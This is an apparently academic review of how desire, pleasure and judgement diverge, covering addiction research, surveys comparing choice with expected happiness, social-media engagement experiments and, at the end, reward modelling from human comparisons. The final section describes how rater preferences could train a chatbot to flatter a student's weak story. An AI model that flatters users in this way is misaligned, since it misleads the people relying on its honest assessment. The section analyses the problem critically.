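The evidence for the theory is weaker for opioids. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), Robinson and Berridge discuss two brain-imaging studies of long-term users in which heroin or a similar drug caused no measurable release of dopamine. In one of them, the heroin still produced a euphoric high. This fits the claim that pleasure doesn't depend on dopamine, but not the claim that opioids sensitise the dopamine system. Robinson and Berridge reply that the scans took place 24 hours after the users'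 last dose of methadone, when tolerance can hide sensitisation, and that the method detects only large changes. Two other studies, of people not dependent on opioids, did find an increase in dopamine release. Robinson and Berridge accept that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory, but still conclude that the theory covers opioids.

The researchers who proposed the theory also wrote both recent reviews. An outside proposal, *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, calls the theory "useful, but incomplete" because it pays little attention to what normally holds motivation back. Another worry is that the theory can explain many negative results. If a study finds no sensitisation, the users may have stopped too recently, or the laboratory may have lacked reminders of drugs. If users report no craving, their wanting may be unconscious. Some evidence supports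 each explanation. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically don't crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over. But together these explanations make it hard to say what result in people would count against the theory.

### Wanting, liking and judging worthwhile

The evidence bears most directly on theories that define desire by pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Carolyn Morillo's argument that episodes of pleasure are releases of dopamine, and that desires are therefore episodes of pleasure. Rats with almost no dopamine still enjoy sugar, which is strong evidence against equating pleasure with dopamine release. Timothy Schroeder instead identifies desire with learning from reward, which he also locates in the dopamine system. The finding that mice learned on caffeine makes his view harder to defend.

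The cocaine users resemble Quinn's man who turns on radios, because their tendency to press one button gave them no obvious reason to press it.

Valuing something is different from wanting or liking it. Two heroin users may crave the drug equally and enjoy it equally, while one judges it worthless and the other thinks it is the best thing in his life. A brain scan or pleasure rating that measured only craving and enjoyment could not distinguish them. A medication could also remove the first user's craving without changing his opinion of heroin.

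Watson claimed that people's motives have sources independent of their judgement, so a desire can persist after a person has rejected it. The experiments make this more plausible by showing that a physical change can alter what an animal pursues without making the thing pursued more pleasant. But they don't test the claim, because rats presumably have no views about what is worth pursuing. Parkinson's patients do have such views, so researchers could ask them before, during and after treatment whether gambling is a good way to spend their money, and how much they want to gamble. Some patients might change their minds about gambling as their urges change.

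The evidence also can't establish how often ordinary choices go against a person's judgement, or even her enjoyment. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally depends on how rewarding a thing is, and that the two diverge mostly when drugs, disease or an experimenter interferes with dopamine.

The evidence also does not settle whether an addict who acts against his judgement could have stopped himself. Aristotle's example of compulsion was a man carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to what happens. Robinson and Berridge accept that addiction is different, since addicts often resist and respond to incentives. They compare it to starvation, which makes food so attractive that few people could refuse it every time. If a recovering addict had a 99 per cent chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others, his chance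 of resisting 300 in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If he relapsed on the last one, the 299 refusals would be better evidence of what he thinks of the drug than the relapse.

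## Surveys of happiness, choice and values

Asking people which option they would choose in a decision, and which they expect to make them happier, is the simplest way to find out how often the two differ.

The answer matters to economists because many of them use reports of happiness or life satisfaction, known as subjective well-being, as a stand-in for utility. Suppose ten minutes less commuting raises people's reported satisfaction as much as an extra $1,000 a year does. An economist might conclude that the ten minutes are worth $1,000 a year to those people. This conclusion assumes that people choose whatever they think will make them happiest or most satisfied.

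### More sleep or more money

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption by surveying 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults by telephone and 633 students at Cornell University. Only the telephone sample was nationally representative.

One scenario offered two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000, but its unusual hours left time for only about six. Most respondents said which job would give them a happier life and which they thought they would choose. The table covers those who answered both questions, except the 8 per cent of students who expected to be equally happy in either job.

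| Sample | Same job for both | Happier with sleep, would choose money | Happier with money, would choose sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Telephone survey | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

Across all the scenarios, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83 per cent of the time. In this scenario, almost everyone whose answers disagreed chose the money, whereas we would expect a fair number of disagreements in each direction if they were only slips. In the six other scenarios that offered money for giving up something, such as a shorter commute or a trip home for Thanksgiving, people also chose the money more often than they expected it to make them happier.

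The figure of 83 per cent depends on which decisions the researchers asked about. Only 5 per cent of students gave conflicting answers when choosing between an apple and an orange, but 38 per cent did when choosing between following their interests and a more practical career. Nearly all of that 38 per cent expected to be happier following their interests but would choose the career. The Denver results also varied with the amount of money involved. Some patients saw the same scenario with three different incomes. An average of 12 per cent gave conflicting answers at any one income, but 22 per cent did so for at least one of the three.

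Asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the gap, since she may infer that the researchers expect different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the share favouring an option differed by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both.

All these choices were hypothetical, which Benjamin and colleagues accept as a limitation. But they point out that what people say can be a better guide to their preferences when temptation or family pressure would distort a real choice. A smoker might choose patches on a questionnaire but cigarettes at the shop, and her questionnaire answer would then be closer to her judgement.

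### Purpose, control, family and status

The Cornell students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, social life and sense of purpose. The researchers then estimated how much each comparison contributed to the students' choices, holding the others constant. Each additional point of expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a 0.46-point increase on a six-point scale of how firmly a student would choose the option. The corresponding figures were 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

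Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of what students would choose. It accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in choices within scenarios, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41 per cent. But these figures combine scenarios as different as choosing fruit for breakfast and choosing a career. In the scenario about interests and careers, expected happiness alone accounted for 24 per cent, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37 per cent. The assumption that people choose what they expect to make them happiest seems least accurate for the decisions they consider important.

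The exact weights are less certain, because aspects that came earlier in the questionnaire received larger weights, and an aspect the researchers left out could have distorted the others. But something besides happiness contributed to the choices in every version of the questionnaire.

### Rankings with consequences

In a follow-up based on real decisions, *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred From Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues surveyed 561 medical students in the United States shortly after they had submitted rankings of the hospital training posts, called residencies, they wanted. A national programme uses these rankings to assign students to posts, where they spend years. The procedure gives them little reason to rank dishonestly. In the survey, the students also ranked the residencies by how happy or satisfied they expected to be in each, and rated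 features such as prestige.

The researchers compared the trade-offs implied by the two kinds of ranking. A marginal rate of substitution is the amount of one thing a person would give up for a little more of another. In an invented example, one extra point of prestige moves a residency up a student's choice ranking as much as two extra points for location, but raises her expected happiness only as much as one. An economist who relied on her expected happiness would then give prestige half its proper value relative to location, if her choices are the standard.

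The study found substantial differences of this kind between the students' choices and their expected well-being. Their choices matched their expected satisfaction with life as a whole more closely than how happy they expected to feel. The earlier Denver survey also found that choices matched life satisfaction better than happiness.

The gap is therefore not limited to choices between imaginary jobs. The students predicted their happiness after submitting their rankings, so some may have talked themselves into expecting to be happiest where they had asked to go. That would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

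### A mistake or another value

Suppose a student expects to be happier with more sleep but would still take a $140,000 job that leaves her less time for it. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues would suspect a mistake, because they argue that people making choices give too much weight to things they can measure, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. But the student may want the money to pay for her mother's care and think that this is worth the lost sleep.

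Benjamin and colleagues asked the Cornell students about any conflicting answers they might have given. Only 7 per cent said that these would be mistakes, though 23 per cent thought they would regret them. Many explained that they were weighing their own happiness against that of family and friends, or against long-term goals such as a successful career. These explanations are some evidence that the choices were not mistakes, but a person who gives salary too much weight may not know it.

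Many respondents also answered a third question, about which option they would want themselves to choose. In 28 per cent of cases, their answer differed from the option they thought they would choose. The third question comes close to asking for a person's judgement rather than her inclination, so this difference suggests that people are often aware of a conflict between the two. Purpose, family and the other factors still mattered when the researchers analysed the choices students wanted themselves to make, so weak willpower can't be the whole reason people choose something other than happiness.

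In a pilot question, students compared a world in which women had gained their present political and economic freedoms with one in which they had not. Among students who chose the world where they expected to be less happy, more chose the one with the freedoms than the one without. It would be strange to say that those who chose the freedoms had miscalculated.

People also make mistakes about happiness itself. In *Is Money Overrated?*, Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026) asked 2,775 Americans how much a 20 per cent rise in income would increase their life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 6.8 points, while the research the economists relied on put the effect for an average person at about one point. After a randomly chosen group was shown this research, their average estimate for themselves was 4.2 points, compared with 7.0 in the control group.

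Those who had read the research also became slightly less willing, by 0.089 standard deviations, to take a job with 20 per cent more pay and 20 per cent longer hours. The results for jobs that meant less sleep or a longer commute, and for a real decision each person was facing, were in the same direction but were not all statistically significant. The experiment suggests that some choices are based on an exaggerated idea of what money does for people, but the benchmark is an average, so any one respondent could be right about herself.

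This error doesn't explain why the students choosing between jobs chose the higher-paying one more often than they predicted it would make them happier. If they also overestimated how happy the money would make them, their choices were even further from what would have made them happiest.

Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião also roughly checked stated choices against real ones. Of the people they reached a month later, 71.5 per cent had made the decision they had described. Of these, 74.3 per cent had done what they had said they preferred.

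### Putting weights on 126 aspects of life

If people want several things besides happiness, a survey could try to measure how much they want each one. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) did this for 126 aspects of life, using more than half a million choices by 896 people.

The respondents worked on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and were not representative of Americans. The first version of the paper reported a sample of 3,358 people, but its main estimates already used only the 896 who had finished nine sets of questions. These respondents answered questions about all 126 aspects, which makes it easier to compare both people and aspects.

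Each respondent rated aspects of her life over the past year on a scale from 0 to 100. She then chose between small changes from those ratings. For example, she might choose between a 2-point rise in her family's happiness and a 4-point rise in how much her cultures and traditions were honoured. The computer set the size of each change at random, from 1 to 8 points.

Let Mⱼ be the marginal utility of aspect j, meaning the value to her of one more point of it, and let Δⱼ be the size of the change on offer. The model assumes that, apart from random error, she chooses a change in aspect j over a change in aspect k if

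Mⱼ × Δⱼ > Mₖ × Δₖ.

Suppose a respondent values a point of family happiness three times as much as a point of respect for her traditions. She would usually choose 2 points of family happiness over 4 points for traditions, be indifferent at 6 and choose traditions at 8. The researchers can therefore estimate the ratio of the two marginal utilities from where people switch from one option to the other.

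To allow for error, the model gives the probability of choosing aspect j as

Φ[(ln Mⱼ − ln Mₖ + ln(Δⱼ/Δₖ)) / σ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is larger for people who answer less consistently. With a σ of 1, the respondent above would choose 2 points of family happiness over 4 points for traditions about 66 per cent of the time. The model estimates a separate M for each person, while assuming that people's values of ln M for an aspect follow a normal distribution.

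According to the revised paper, respondents cared most about family, money and health, not necessarily in that order. In the first version's estimates, a point of children's health was worth about 67 times as much to parents as a point of the average aspect. That was an outlier. A point of life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average. The researchers also had ChatGPT write short descriptions of the aspects, and used an algorithm to group similar ones. These are some of the group averages:

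| Group of aspects | Value of one more point (average aspect = 1) |
|---|---|
| Family health and well-being | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

These values are for a small increase in each thing, so they depend on how much people already have. A person who sleeps well may give little weight to a one-point improvement in her sleep, though she would be desperate without any sleep. For many aspects, people with lower ratings valued improvement more. Benjamin and colleagues found that preferences differed a great deal between individuals but little between demographic groups. Older people gave more weight than younger people to physical health, for instance, but about the same weight to feeling calm or having time with loved ones.

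The low figures for justice and trust show that people expect to gain little personally from public causes, but can't show that people care little about them. *Web Appendix for “What Do People Want?”* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instructions for the follow-up surveys. When a choice involved the community, the nation or the world, respondents had to consider only what it meant for themselves and their loved ones, and to imagine moving to one of two planets whose other inhabitants would be unaffected. A respondent who cared about justice for strangers would have had to set that aside.

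According to the first version, the researchers were measuring preferences and thought that values and desires would differ little from preferences in these surveys. That is plausible for children's health but less so for an aspect such as being "a winner in life", which a man might crave while thinking the craving childish. The researchers asked respondents which option they thought they would choose, so his honest answer would reveal the craving but not his opinion of it.

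### Wants that people would rather not admit

Respondents may also avoid honest answers that would embarrass them, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Children's health had the highest weight of any aspect, and aspects to do with status were near the bottom, so a sceptic could say that respondents were trying to look good.

Benjamin and colleagues tested for this by asking some of the respondents, for each aspect, whether a person would play down wanting it because it might make them look bad. Wanting a higher income than the people around you scored as the most embarrassing, and children's health as one of the least. Less embarrassing aspects tended to have higher estimated marginal utilities. Predicted marginal utility was about 15 times as high at the least embarrassing end of the scale as at the most embarrassing end, a difference of 2.69 in logarithms.

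That is a large effect, but embarrassment accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation between aspects. Removing its effect statistically left the order much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Some admirable aspects also ranked low, with feeling generous 107th out of 126 and doing one's duty 103rd.

The correction may go too far, because parents want their children to be healthy whether or not anyone approves. The revised paper therefore gives a range, from estimates that take the answers at face value to ones that probably overcorrect. Getting more honest answers is also difficult. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) review techniques for doing so and warn that these can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

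### Adding the weights into an index

Estimates like these could replace a single happiness question in official statistics. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, proposed an index of this kind and surveyed about 4,600 Americans to find weights for it. For small changes, the change in a person's index is

M₁Δw₁ + M₂Δw₂ + M₃Δw₃ + …,

where Δwⱼ is the change in her rating of aspect j. Suppose that a new job raises her financial security by 3 points and lowers her sleep by 5. If we borrow the group averages from the table, the index rises by 3 × 2.70 − 5 × 1.04 = 2.9. A survey that only asked how happy she felt might show a fall.

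The sum is correct only if respondents imagined each aspect changing while all the others stayed the same. This is hard to do when aspects overlap. Someone who can't imagine feeling happier without also enjoying life more will include the enjoyment in the value she puts on happiness, and the index will count it twice.

The weights come from what people say they would choose, so the index has the strengths and weaknesses of those answers. For the student, it would count her mother's care, but it would also reflect any excessive weight she put on salary.

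### One person's 70 and another person's

A national index also has to combine the ratings of different people, who may use the scale differently. One man might rate an ordinary good week 85, while his equally contented neighbour reserves scores above 80 for rare occasions such as weddings. Researchers can check for this by asking both men to rate something that is the same for everybody. If the first man rates that higher too, part of the gap between their happiness ratings probably comes from how they use the scale.

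Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, found substantial differences in how about 3,350 online workers used response scales. These differences were correlated with demographic characteristics, so they may not cancel out when researchers compare groups. Adjusting for them changed the results of some standard analyses but not others.

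People may also have different things in mind when they answer a survey question. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked respondents what they had been thinking about when they answered common well-being questions. The answers differed from what researchers usually assume, and also between social groups. One woman who answers 70 may be including her children's happiness and her hopes for next year, while another who gives the same answer may be describing only how she feels this month.

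The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Many surveys offer only ordered answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". The answers show which category is higher but not by how much, just as ordinal utility gives only a ranking. Suppose two towns answer as follows:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
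|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Southtown | 25% | 35% | 40% |

If we score the answers 1, 2 and 3, Southtown is happier on average, by 2.15 to 2.10. If we score them 1, 2.5 and 3, Northtown is happier, by 2.45 to 2.33. We can't tell from the answers which scoring is right.

Economists often deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution and estimating its mean μ and standard deviation σ for each group. Bond and Lang showed that this doesn't solve the problem unless the standard deviations are exactly equal. If happiness h is normally distributed, then eʰ ranks everyone in the same order and would produce the same survey answers, but its mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). Suppose group A has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Group A is happier on the original scale. On the new scale,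 group A's mean is 2.7 and group B's is 4.2, because the few very happy people in group B now count for much more. Bond and Lang applied transformations like this to nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in all of them.

One reply, recommended by Le-Yu Chen and colleagues, is to compare medians. The person in the middle stays in the middle under any scoring that keeps the order, so group A's median remains higher on the new scale, at 1.65 to 1.35. But a median describes only the middle of a group, so this doesn't answer the objection for anyone who wants to add up a nation's happiness.

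Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik reply that many reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the available evidence suggests they use it fairly evenly. Northtown and Southtown suit Bond and Lang's argument because their averages are so close that scoring "pretty happy" at 2.15 would reverse their order. When one group is well ahead, reversing the order may require assuming that one step on the scale is many times larger than the next.

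Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used response times to learn about differences among people who give the same answer. Someone who is clearly "very happy" tends to say so quickly, while someone on the borderline hesitates. Liu and Netzer rejected the usual assumptions in some cases, but overall their evidence supported the direction of conventional results.

The replies make it reasonable to trust large differences that hold under several plausible scorings, but they don't justify much confidence in small differences between averages, particularly when one group's answers are more spread out. A finer scale helps a little, which is one reason the survey of 126 aspects used ratings from 0 to 100, but it can't guarantee that the step from 50 to 60 is as large as the step from 80 to 90. To check whether their ranking of aspects depended on the size of a point, the researchers also measured changes in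 standard deviations, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.992.

### Asking about values directly

In Schwartz's questionnaires, unlike in these surveys, people report their standards. In the Schwartz Value Survey, they rate items such as wealth or social justice as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In a later questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and say how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 of these descriptions.

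The answers yield scores for Schwartz's ten basic values, which he arranges in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, so a person who puts a high priority on helping others should tend to put a low one on power.

Differences in scale use matter here too, because some people rate nearly everything as important. Schwartz usually corrects for this by subtracting each person's average rating from all of her scores. If one woman rates pleasure 5 and averages 5.5 across all the items, her adjusted score is −0.5. If another rates pleasure 4.5 and averages 3.5, her adjusted score is +1, so pleasure is a higher priority for her even though she rated it lower. The adjustment shows each person's priorities, but it removes any real difference in how much people care about things overall.

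Scores on values surveys predict some behaviour. Gian Vittorio Caprara and colleagues surveyed 3,044 Italians who had voted in the 2001 election, and found that values predicted their choice of coalition better than personality traits did. Centre-left voters gave more weight to universalism, which includes concern for all people and for nature, while centre-right voters gave more weight to security.

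People's values predict some kinds of everyday behavior better than others. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared people's values with how often they behaved in ways that express them, as reported by themselves or by others who knew them. The relation was strong for tradition and stimulation (novelty and excitement), moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and weak for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

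Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain why some values predict behavior better than others. Most people help a colleague who asks, whether they prize kindness or just don't want to seem rude, so their benevolence scores don't predict well who helps. Few norms require anyone to go parachuting, so the people who do it mostly value excitement. If this is right, a weak correlation between values and behavior doesn't show that people misreported their values.

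Importance ratings also show the order of people's priorities better than the size of the differences between them. When Benjamin and colleagues asked people how important each of the 126 aspects was to them, their ratings correlated at 0.84 with the logarithms of the marginal utilities. Equal steps in rated importance therefore corresponded roughly to equal ratios of marginal utility. If each step doubled marginal utility, for example, an aspect rated 7 would have four times the marginal utility of one rated 5. Schwartz's scores may compress differences in the same way, but the survey didn't test his questions.

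A weak correlation between values and conduct can also arise when people fail to act on values they hold. A smoker might sincerely rate self-discipline near the top of the scale, and her smoking would then lower the correlation. Another smoker who gave the same rating to impress an interviewer would lower it too, and nobody could tell from the correlation alone which of them was sincere.

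## Products and AI systems that learn from choices

Companies that run apps and websites record what users click on, how long they watch and when they leave, and use these records to decide what to show next. They rarely ask users what they want. Social media is an unusually good test of this method, because researchers can measure people's use to the minute and also ask them what they think of it.

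### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), which tested tools for limiting Facebook use, reports that 580 people in the deactivation experiment deactivated their accounts and 1,081 formed the control group.

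The people who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised and they reported slightly higher well-being. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, puts the gain in well-being at 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. A later experiment with Facebook and Instagram found a gain of about 0.05 standard deviations.

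After four weeks off Facebook, participants used it less than the control group did and put a lower value on it. Economists often measure the value of a free product by how much people would need to be paid to give it up. If a month away lowers that amount, the original figure may have partly reflected habit or a mistaken idea of what life without Facebook would be like. Allcott and colleagues conclude that such measures may overstate how much users benefit.

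The gain in well-being doesn't show that everyone should leave Facebook. A user who thinks she ought to follow the news might accept being slightly less happy to know more about it. Many users who want to cut down have narrower aims than quitting, such as scrolling less while still posting in a university group, or staying off Facebook during exams but not holidays.

### Time that people would not have chosen in advance

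Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated how much social media use comes from poor self-control. They counted a person as having a self-control problem if she consumes more today than she would have chosen in advance. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use, and the study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

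A randomly chosen group could use the app to set daily time limits. The limits took effect the next day, and participants mostly couldn't override them on the spot. 78 per cent set limits that constrained them and kept using them to the end, though nobody paid them to. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits, which would make little sense if they expected to stop when they meant to.

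The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. While the payments lasted, these people used the apps 56 minutes less a day. They still used them 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps today therefore seems to increase use later. Using a model that allows for this effect, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use.

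That figure depends on simplifying assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. It also comes from people who answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. The researchers used the surveys to guide participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and merely offering the limits would probably have had a smaller effect. However, the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the national population more closely.

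Individuals also differ widely from the average. According to Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how much they used their phones. People can also use a product more than they would like and still benefit from it. The policy brief estimates that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms provide benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. But if those benefit estimates are based on what people would need to be paid to leave, the Facebook experiment suggests they may be too high.

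Choosing something in advance can differ from judging it best. A man who sets a 30-minute limit at breakfast may be in the middle of a good conversation with his brother that evening and judge correctly that it is worth another half-hour. Still, someone who sets a limit a day ahead is probably closer to what Watson called a cool moment than someone who decides with the phone in hand.

### Wishing that a platform did not exist

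Some people would prefer that an app not exist, even though they have no trouble controlling their use of it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 college students, whose answers could have real financial consequences. The researchers first measured how much each student would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks while other people stayed. By this standard measure, the platforms made students better off. But a popular platform can make life worse for people who don't use it, for example because they miss out on what their friends are doing. The estimated benefit became negative when the researchers accounted for this, and many active users preferred that the platform not exist.

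Suppose a student would have to be paid $50 to leave Instagram by herself, because her friends would still arrange their weekends there, but would pay $20 for everyone to leave, including her. She opens the app because her friends are on it, not because she is giving in to temptation. While they are there, using it may be what she judges best, and a time limit would only make her miss more invitations. She can get what she wants only if other people leave too.

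Her record of use is good evidence about the choice she faces every day, between staying on Instagram and leaving while others stay. It isn't evidence about whether she would prefer a world without Instagram, because the app never gives her that choice. The result may be stronger among students than among older people, whose social lives probably depend less on a single platform.

### Why longer sessions can be worth less

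In March 2026, the decision in the American case *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a company could make similar mistakes while trying to make its users happy. They compare such a company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host refills the bowl because he thinks she must love them, while she is hoping he will take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, he would probably have been right to refill it.

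The model by Kleinberg and colleagues divides a user scrolling through a stream of posts into a reflective system and an impulsive one. While she is still interested, each post is worth v to her on average, but by reading it she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each post, she is still interested with probability q. Once she loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to her, but the impulsive system may keep her scrolling. The probability that a post has this effect is p, which they call its moreishness.

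On average, she sees 1/(1 − q) posts while she is interested and gains v − W from each. She then sees another p/(1 − p) posts and loses W on each. So, if she visits at all,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The table shows what happens as posts become more moreish, if v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts seen per visit | Benefit to the user |
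|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.96, a visit would leave her 4 points worse off than staying away. Her reflective system foresees this, so she stops opening the app. Sessions are longest just before that point, at 30 posts, when her benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the content that keeps a user longest leaves her no better off than if she had never visited. A company that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until its most engaged users suddenly quit.

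It also couldn't tell good changes from bad ones, because both can produce recorded sessions of the same average length. Starting from the first row, it could double the average session to 20 posts by finding material that holds her interest for longer (raising q to 0.95), which would raise her benefit from 20 to 40. It could also double the average by raising p to about 0.91, but her benefit would then fall to 10.

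Moreish content isn't always bad for users, since a post that makes it hard to stop may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, so that v = 3 + p, the user benefits most when p is about 0.68 and she sees about 12 posts per visit. The longest sessions, of about 40 posts, again bring her no benefit. A company that aimed for longer sessions would therefore help her at first but eventually harm her.

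The model assumes that users correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit. Participants in the time-limit experiment underestimated their future use by about 4 per cent, so real users may keep visiting after the benefit becomes negative. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's real ones. This fits the guest who has eaten too many chips, but the man who wholeheartedly rides his motorcycle too fast might object.

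### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

When users judge posts one at a time, they can say that they don't want posts that held their attention. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of the Twitter feed for 806 American users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply to, share or linger over them. The other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension collected the tweets without showing them to the user. Users then read them all in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

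Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower than the chronological feed's political tweets (by 0.18). The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75), and its tweets made users feel worse about their political opponents (0.17). Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. For political tweets, at least, time and attention seem to have been a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

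Part of the difference could have come from whom people follow, since the algorithm's feed can include tweets from accounts they don't follow. Milli and colleagues therefore built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets she had rated highest out of about 20. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. It had about as much hostility towards the other side as the algorithm's feed.

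Some of these users apparently wanted, on reflection, to hear mostly from their own side, so careful judgement does not always favour fair-minded tweets over partisan ones. The comparison is limited because half of the small pool of tweets came from the algorithm, and users might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side.

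The study measured quick answers about 20 tweets, and tired respondents may not have thought hard about the last few. Choices about whom to follow also don't record people's judgement independently of the algorithm, since people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

### Turning ratings into a reward function

Developers of chatbots collect judgements on a much larger scale. A language model that has only learned to predict text can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers commonly train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two replies to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to their choices. They then adjust the model to give replies that score higher.

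The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater chooses A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the Boltzmann model from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to two options with β set to 1. Developers train a neural network to produce the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. The network can then also score replies that nobody has rated.

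Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether her short story is ready to send to a magazine. One reply calls the story wonderful, another says frankly that the ending doesn't work, and a third is vague. If 80 out of 100 raters prefer the praise to the frank reply, the praise scores higher by ln(80/20), or 1.39. If 60 out of 100 prefer the frank reply to the vague one, the frank reply scores higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. The praise is then 1.79 points ahead of the vague reply, so the model predicts that about 86 out of 100 raters would prefer the praise, though nobody has compared those two replies.

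The raters may have chosen the praise because they read the story and judged that it deserved praise. Or they may have judged the frank reply better by 1 point but felt an immediate attraction, worth 2.39 points, to the praise. The gap is 1.39 points in both cases, so developers would train the chatbot to praise the story either way. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that more ratings of the same kind would not show how much of the gap came from judgement.

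The scores also don't distinguish how many raters prefer a reply from how strongly they prefer it. If 99 raters out of 100 slightly prefer a reply with shorter paragraphs, it leads by 4.6 points, more than three times the lead of the praise. Yet the 20 raters who wanted the truth about the story may have cared far more about their choice than anybody cared about paragraph length. Some developers also ask raters how much better one reply is, but the basic model doesn't use this information.

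In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) make a related criticism, arguing that this kind of training treats feedback the same way whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference, and that a choice between two replies doesn't show why the rater made it. Raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, considered whether replies were helpful, honest and harmless, but the developers combined their answers into a single score.

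Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed statements from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how AI systems should behave, to see what comparisons might miss. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the statements. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and others unpopular views. Many made distinctions that a choice between two replies can't express, such as between how a system should behave by default and when a user asks for something else.

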